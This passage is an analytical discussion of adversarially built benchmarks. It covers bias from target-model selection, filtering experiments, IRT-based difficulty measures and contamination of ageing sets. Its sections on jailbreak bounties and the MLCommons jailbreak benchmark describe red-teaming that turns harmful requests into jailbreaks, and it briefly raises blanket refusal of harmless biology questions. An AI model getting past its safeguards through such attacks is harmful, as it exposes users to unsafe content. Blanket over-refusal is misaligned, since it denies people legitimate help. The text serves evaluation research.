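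Anthropic's two tests show how easily a prize can go unclaimed by chance. In the public demonstration, one team among 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. If one success per 339 people is typical, a group of 183, the size of the first test, would find none 58% of the time. Counting the nearly universal jailbreak lowers this to 34%. The lack of a winner in the first test is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the later version. The calculation does not show that the two were equally easy to break, because the systems, tasks and participants differed.

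People also compare a prize with what else they could do with their time. Someone who expects to need 200 hours for a 10% chance at $25,000 would earn an average of $12.50 an hour, or $25 an hour with the new prize of $50,000. Experts who can earn far more elsewhere may not apply, while an attacker who wants the harmful information has a reason other than money to keep trying.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. Outsiders could judge that claim better if they knew how many attempts each successful jailbreak took on both models, with similar attackers and the same rules. They would also need to know how often each model refuses harmless questions, since a developer whose model refused all biology questions would never have to pay a bounty for dangerous biology answers.

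## Comparing models on sets built to make models fail

Developers often cite scores on adversarially collected sets as evidence that one model is better than another. The comparison is unfair if one of the models, or a closely related one, was the target model. It also becomes harder to interpret as a set ages, because newer models may have trained on its items.

### The objection to adversarial benchmarks

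Bowman and Dahl argue that a clearly higher score on a benchmark should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task, so the items have to cover the full range of skills the task involves. A set built from one model's failures may omit skills that model has, and another model can score well on it just by making different mistakes. A low score is also hard to interpret. If the first model was bad at dates, a reading test built from its failures might consist mostly of questions about dates, and a model that reads well in general could score badly only because it is also bad at dates.

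They concede that filtering can remove items that are easy only because of accidental clues, but conclude that building a benchmark from model failures is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it useful. They also worry that developers could deliberately make a new model's mistakes differ from the target's by avoiding the target's training data.

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a set of one model's failures.

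| Criterion | What it requires | Effect of keeping only a target's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clearly higher score means greater ability at the task | The set may leave out skills that the target has |
| Reliable answers | Testers remove wrong keys and deal with ambiguous items | Wrong and disputed keys become more common |
| Statistical power | The set can detect any difference between models that matters | Hard items help, unless every model is close to guessing |
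| No reward for bias | A model without harmful social biases scores higher than an otherwise equal model with them | The selection does nothing to ensure this |

Bowman goes further in the undated slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, concluding that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as a measure of performance. Any imperfect model scores 0% on a set of its own failures, and organisers could test a person only on questions that person got wrong and report that the person has no ability. The conclusion is right if we read the score as accuracy on the task, but a held-out model's score still measures what share of the target model's failures the held-out model avoids, which helps show whether a weakness is widespread. Bowman also considers adversarial collection promising for training data, for analysing models and for comparing the robustness of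 a known group of models.

The Dynabench paper answers several objections of this kind, though it does not mention Bowman and Dahl. Kiela and colleagues argue that a model's worst performance is more interesting than its average, because the worst case matters most in critical systems. If a set depends too heavily on one target model, they suggest targeting several of the best models with different designs. They accept that nobody can test against models that do not exist yet, but they hope that today's models are together good enough for their errors to be close to those of later models. They do not guarantee this.

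This reply partly changes the purpose of the test. A set of worst cases can be useful without covering the whole task, but ranking models on it does not rank their ability at the task. Whether building the set against several target models can make the ranking fair depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

### How the choice of target changes a ranking

Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. They both fail the same 40 questions, and each fails another 60 that the other answers correctly. A weaker model, C, answers 800 correctly. It fails 30 of the 40 questions that A and B both fail, 25 from each group of 60, and 120 that A and B both answer correctly. The table shows how the three models score on sets that organisers could build from these questions.

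| Questions kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Those that A fails | 100 | 0% | 60% | 45% |
| Those that B fails | 100 | 60% | 0% | 45% |
| Those that A or B fails | 160 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Those that both A and B fail | 40 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

When A is the only target, B scores 60 points higher than A, although the two are equally good, and even C, the weakest model, beats A. If the organisers use both A and B as targets and keep every question that either model fails, A and B tie again. But C now comes first, because the set leaves out the 120 questions that only C fails. Adding targets can therefore make comparisons among the targets fair without making comparisons with a held-out model fair.

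B and C do rank correctly on A's failures, where both are held-out models. Even this comparison can go wrong if one of them resembles the target. If B were a later version of A and repeated 80 of A's 100 mistakes, it would score 20% and rank below C, even though it still answered 90% of all the questions correctly.

### An experiment with 18 target models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects on real data in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four existing data sets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each data set against each model in turn, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

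Their filter, adapted from a method called AFLite, uses the target's internal representation of each item, not just its answers. The target first trains briefly on the task, then converts each item into this representation, a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers learn to predict the correct answer from these numbers, each using a different random part of the training data. If enough of them get a test item right, the program removes it and starts another round. The remaining items are those whose answers the classifiers cannot easily predict.

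Filtering with stronger target models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After the set was filtered with the strongest target, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. On the two common-sense sets, most models still scored well above guessing.

The ranking of the models also changed with the target. On MNLI and SNLI, strong targets greatly distorted it. On the common-sense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied. Phang and colleagues point out that some of these changes are to be expected. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. On a filtered set of 500 items, for example, sampling error alone would be about plus or minus 4 points. The seven best models on the original MNLI were also within 1.7 points of each other,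 so another ordinary test might have changed their order too.

When the same pretrained model served as both the target and the model under test, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, a pattern that chance does not explain. The researchers had trained the two copies separately for the task, so the disadvantage came from something the copies shared. The experiment doesn't show how far this disadvantage extends to other models from the same family.

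Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Adversarial NLI, whose items people wrote to fool a live model. After training on ordinary data, most models scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3, but RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored well below chance. The organisers had used several copies of RoBERTa with different random starting points, yet a newly trained copy still did badly. Varying the starting point is evidently not enough to remove this disadvantage, which supports Kiela and colleagues' advice to use models with different designs.

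The filter also selected items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority's label became the answer key. These people agreed strongly on the items that the filter removed in its first round, but the stronger the target, the less they agreed on the items that remained. Some of the remaining items may be difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would probably say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. If the answer key is no, a model that answers yes is marked wrong, and the filter is likely to keep the item.

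People who write items against a model can add to this problem. Bowman warns that common collection interfaces make it easy for them to accidentally settle a debatable answer against the target model. Phang and colleagues found that disputed items were favored whichever model was the target, so using several targets wouldn't help. They suggest collecting more human labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

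### Held-out models have to be strong enough

Testing a held-out model shows whether a set's results depend on the model it was built against, but the finding may not apply to stronger models. Ovcharov (2026) demonstrates this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. The filter removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone, rather than those it could answer when shown both the question and the options.

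Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from their options alone. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is legal language, so someone who knows the civil code could choose it without reading the question. To filter out such questions, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's options, without the question, in eight random orders. He removed the questions the model got right at least five times and kept 8,128.

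On these, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. After Ovcharov corrected for any tendency to favor a particular answer position, only four of 18 held-out models scored well above guessing. The other 14 stayed within about 3 points of it. A tester who checked the filtered set with one of those 14 would have concluded that the options alone did not help models find the answer.

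The same test found no such problem in LEXam, a set of law exam questions whose options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question. Changing the format can therefore solve a problem that filtering with one model merely hides.

### Reporting targets separately or excluding them

Readers need to know which of the models tested on a set were also used to build it. Selection can even work in those models' favour. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Since refusing is the desired behaviour, the set may make those families look safer than they are. To check for this, *JMedEthicBench* compares the five families with three models that took no part in the filtering, and the exact versions used in filtering with other versions from the same families. A difference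 between the groups would still be hard to interpret, because one group may be safer on any set of questions.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a stricter rule for the benchmark it released in October 2026. The benchmark uses published techniques to turn 264 harmful requests into jailbreaks (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Some techniques query a model repeatedly and revise the prompt until it works. The rule bars scoring any model that helped create attacks or choose their settings, because attacks adapted to that model would put it at a disadvantage. It also bars scoring models that serve as judges.

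Scoring Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight models, broke this rule because it had helped generate the prompts for one of the 11 attacks. The organisers noticed only after the tests and kept both the model and the attack in the results. They calculate that dropping the attack could lower the model's rate of unsafe replies under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10, which is 6 points if R is 40%. They report that this would not change the model's grade.

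The calculation covers only that one attack. The organisers also tuned the settings for all the attacks on three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, so its disadvantage could be larger than the formula allows. The scored copy had a slightly different name from the copy that generated the prompts. For the next version, the organisers plan to check for matches before testing by comparing the underlying models rather than their names.

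Bowman and Dahl suggest another way to compare models, which is to measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each one. Every model is then a target, so none is at a special disadvantage. Guo and colleagues recorded one such measure, the number of attempts per successful attack, for three versions of GPT-5 Mini. However, each comparison requires new work from people of similar skill, whereas a finished test set takes little effort to reuse.

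### Estimating skill and difficulty together

A raw score treats every item alike. An item response model, a statistical method common in educational testing, instead estimates the skill of each person or model together with the difficulty of each item. In the version used by Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, the chance that someone with skill β gets an item right is

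p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

Here θ is the item's difficulty and γ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong answerers from weak ones. If skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With γ = 1, someone whose skill is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and someone one unit below succeeds 27%. With γ = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. An ambiguous question tends to have a low γ, because skill hardly helps in answering it.

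Sung and colleagues use these estimates to calculate ADVSCORE, a measure of how much harder an item is for models than for people:

ADVSCORE = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The margin μ is the chance that a skilled person gets the item right minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of each group. The term δ measures how much the expected success of the most skilled people varies, and lowers the score of items that may be ambiguous. The term κ raises the score of items that separate strong from weak answerers, and for this model it equals 1 − e^(−γ). A set's ADVSCORE is the average score of its items. A positive value means the set is harder for models than for people.

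The researchers compared four sets using answers from people and from ten models released between 2020 and 2024.

| Set | Margin μ | Discrimination κ | Disagreement δ | ADVSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (questions by trivia experts) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (quiz questions) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (claims to check) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (questions that combine two facts) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

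One AdvQA item asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of "BRICS". People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 named the country, "Russia", instead of its president.

Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they appeared. TrickMe was the hardest set for models relative to people in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. AdvQA's score fell least. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so they no longer serve their original purpose, though Bamboogle still separates strong from weak answerers well enough to be useful as an ordinary test.

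AdvQA's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The same team designed both AdvQA and the measure. Some of the human answers for AdvQA came from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came only from online workers, so part of the difference may come from who answered. AdvQA's questions date from 2023, so its values for earlier years come from running older models on newer questions.

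An item response model does not by itself correct for the choice of target. It describes each model with a single skill level, but a target fails the items in its own set because of its particular mistakes. If testers include the target when they estimate difficulty, it will look less skilled than it is. They can avoid this by leaving out the target's answers to items chosen because it failed them.

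### Why scores rise on an ageing set

On the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, the leading score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. Better models most likely explain much of the rise, but selection and training on the questions may also have contributed.

The organisers had kept questions that the leading models of 2024 failed, so those models' scores started close to zero. An equally able model with different errors would have scored higher, as B does on A's failures in the example above. Part of the gap between the original targets and any later model may therefore come from how the organisers selected the questions. Comparing two later, non-target models largely avoids this problem.

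The questions have also been public since early 2025, so later models may have seen them, with their answers, in training. The organisers kept some questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably memorised some answers, but if it does equally well on both, memorisation is unlikely to explain its score.

The remaining failures also become less informative as scores rise. Zhai and colleagues' review changed about 26% of the text-only questions, and GPT-5.2 had failed 86% of these in their original form. If the leading model of September 2026 also failed 86% of the original versions, these questions would account for 22 of the 38.6 points it lost, or 58%. Even higher scores on the uncorrected set could be a warning sign, since a model can match a wrong answer key by memorising it.

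### Private items, new items and comparability

MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, partly so that developers cannot train on them, but lets authorised auditors see the detailed evidence. The original requests, however, come from a public practice set of about 12,000. A model trained on those requests might refuse them more reliably without resisting the attacks any better, which would make the attacks appear more damaging.

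Private items can also leak during testing, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights, partly to control what happens to the data, but this left out many of the most widely used models.

Replacing a challenge set regularly limits the damage from leaks but makes progress harder to follow. Suppose the leading model's score on a set rises from 15% to 60% in a year. The organisers then build a new set from that model's failures, and the next leading model scores 15% on it. A chart of the leading score on each new set would look flat, even though models had improved. Kiela and colleagues compare this to machine translation contests, whose organisers use a new test set each year and accept that scores from different years are not comparable.

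Organisers can restore some comparability by running older models on the new items, if those models are still available. They can also keep some items from the old set, so that an item response model can place both sets on one scale of difficulty. These shared items should include some that the target model got right, because its failures alone give almost no information about its ability.

A fixed private set with checked answers is better for tracking progress over several years. Organisers who want to find the weaknesses of the newest models need new items, and they can accept that the scores will not form a continuous series.

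### Why the failure rate does not apply to ordinary use

In the example with models A, B and C, B fails 40% of the questions in the set built from A's failures, but only 10% of all the questions. Its overall failure rate combines two groups of questions:

(share that A fails × B's failure rate on those) + (share that A gets right × B's failure rate on those)
= 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.067 = 10%.

The collected set provides only B's 40% failure rate on questions that A failed. Even if we also know that A fails 10% of all the questions, B's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, because the set contains none of the questions that A got right. Organisers who filtered an existing pool can solve this by testing B on a random sample of the questions they removed.

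That gives the failure rate for the pool, which may not resemble ordinary use either. When contributors write items to defeat a model, the pool consists of their attempts. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that paid online workers do not represent the general population and that the setting makes their texts unnatural. Reweighting cannot fix this unless someone knows how often each kind of item occurs in ordinary use.

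The MLCommons results need the same caution. On average, the eight models gave unsafe replies to 11.1% of the original requests and 18.7% of the attacks. Neither figure estimates how often a user will receive an unsafe reply. The organisers chose only requests that had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 systems, and favoured those that most of the systems had handled safely. They also chose the attack settings that worked best in their trials. The difference of 7.6 percentage points is more informative because both rates come from the same requests, but it applies only to these requests, attacks and models.

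Bowman warns that people who treat scores on these sets as absolute performance will underestimate what current models can do. This may discourage companies from using unreliable systems, but a company that finds its system working much better than researchers claimed may stop listening to their other warnings. To estimate how often its system fails in use, a company needs a random sample of the inputs the system receives, with answers people have checked.
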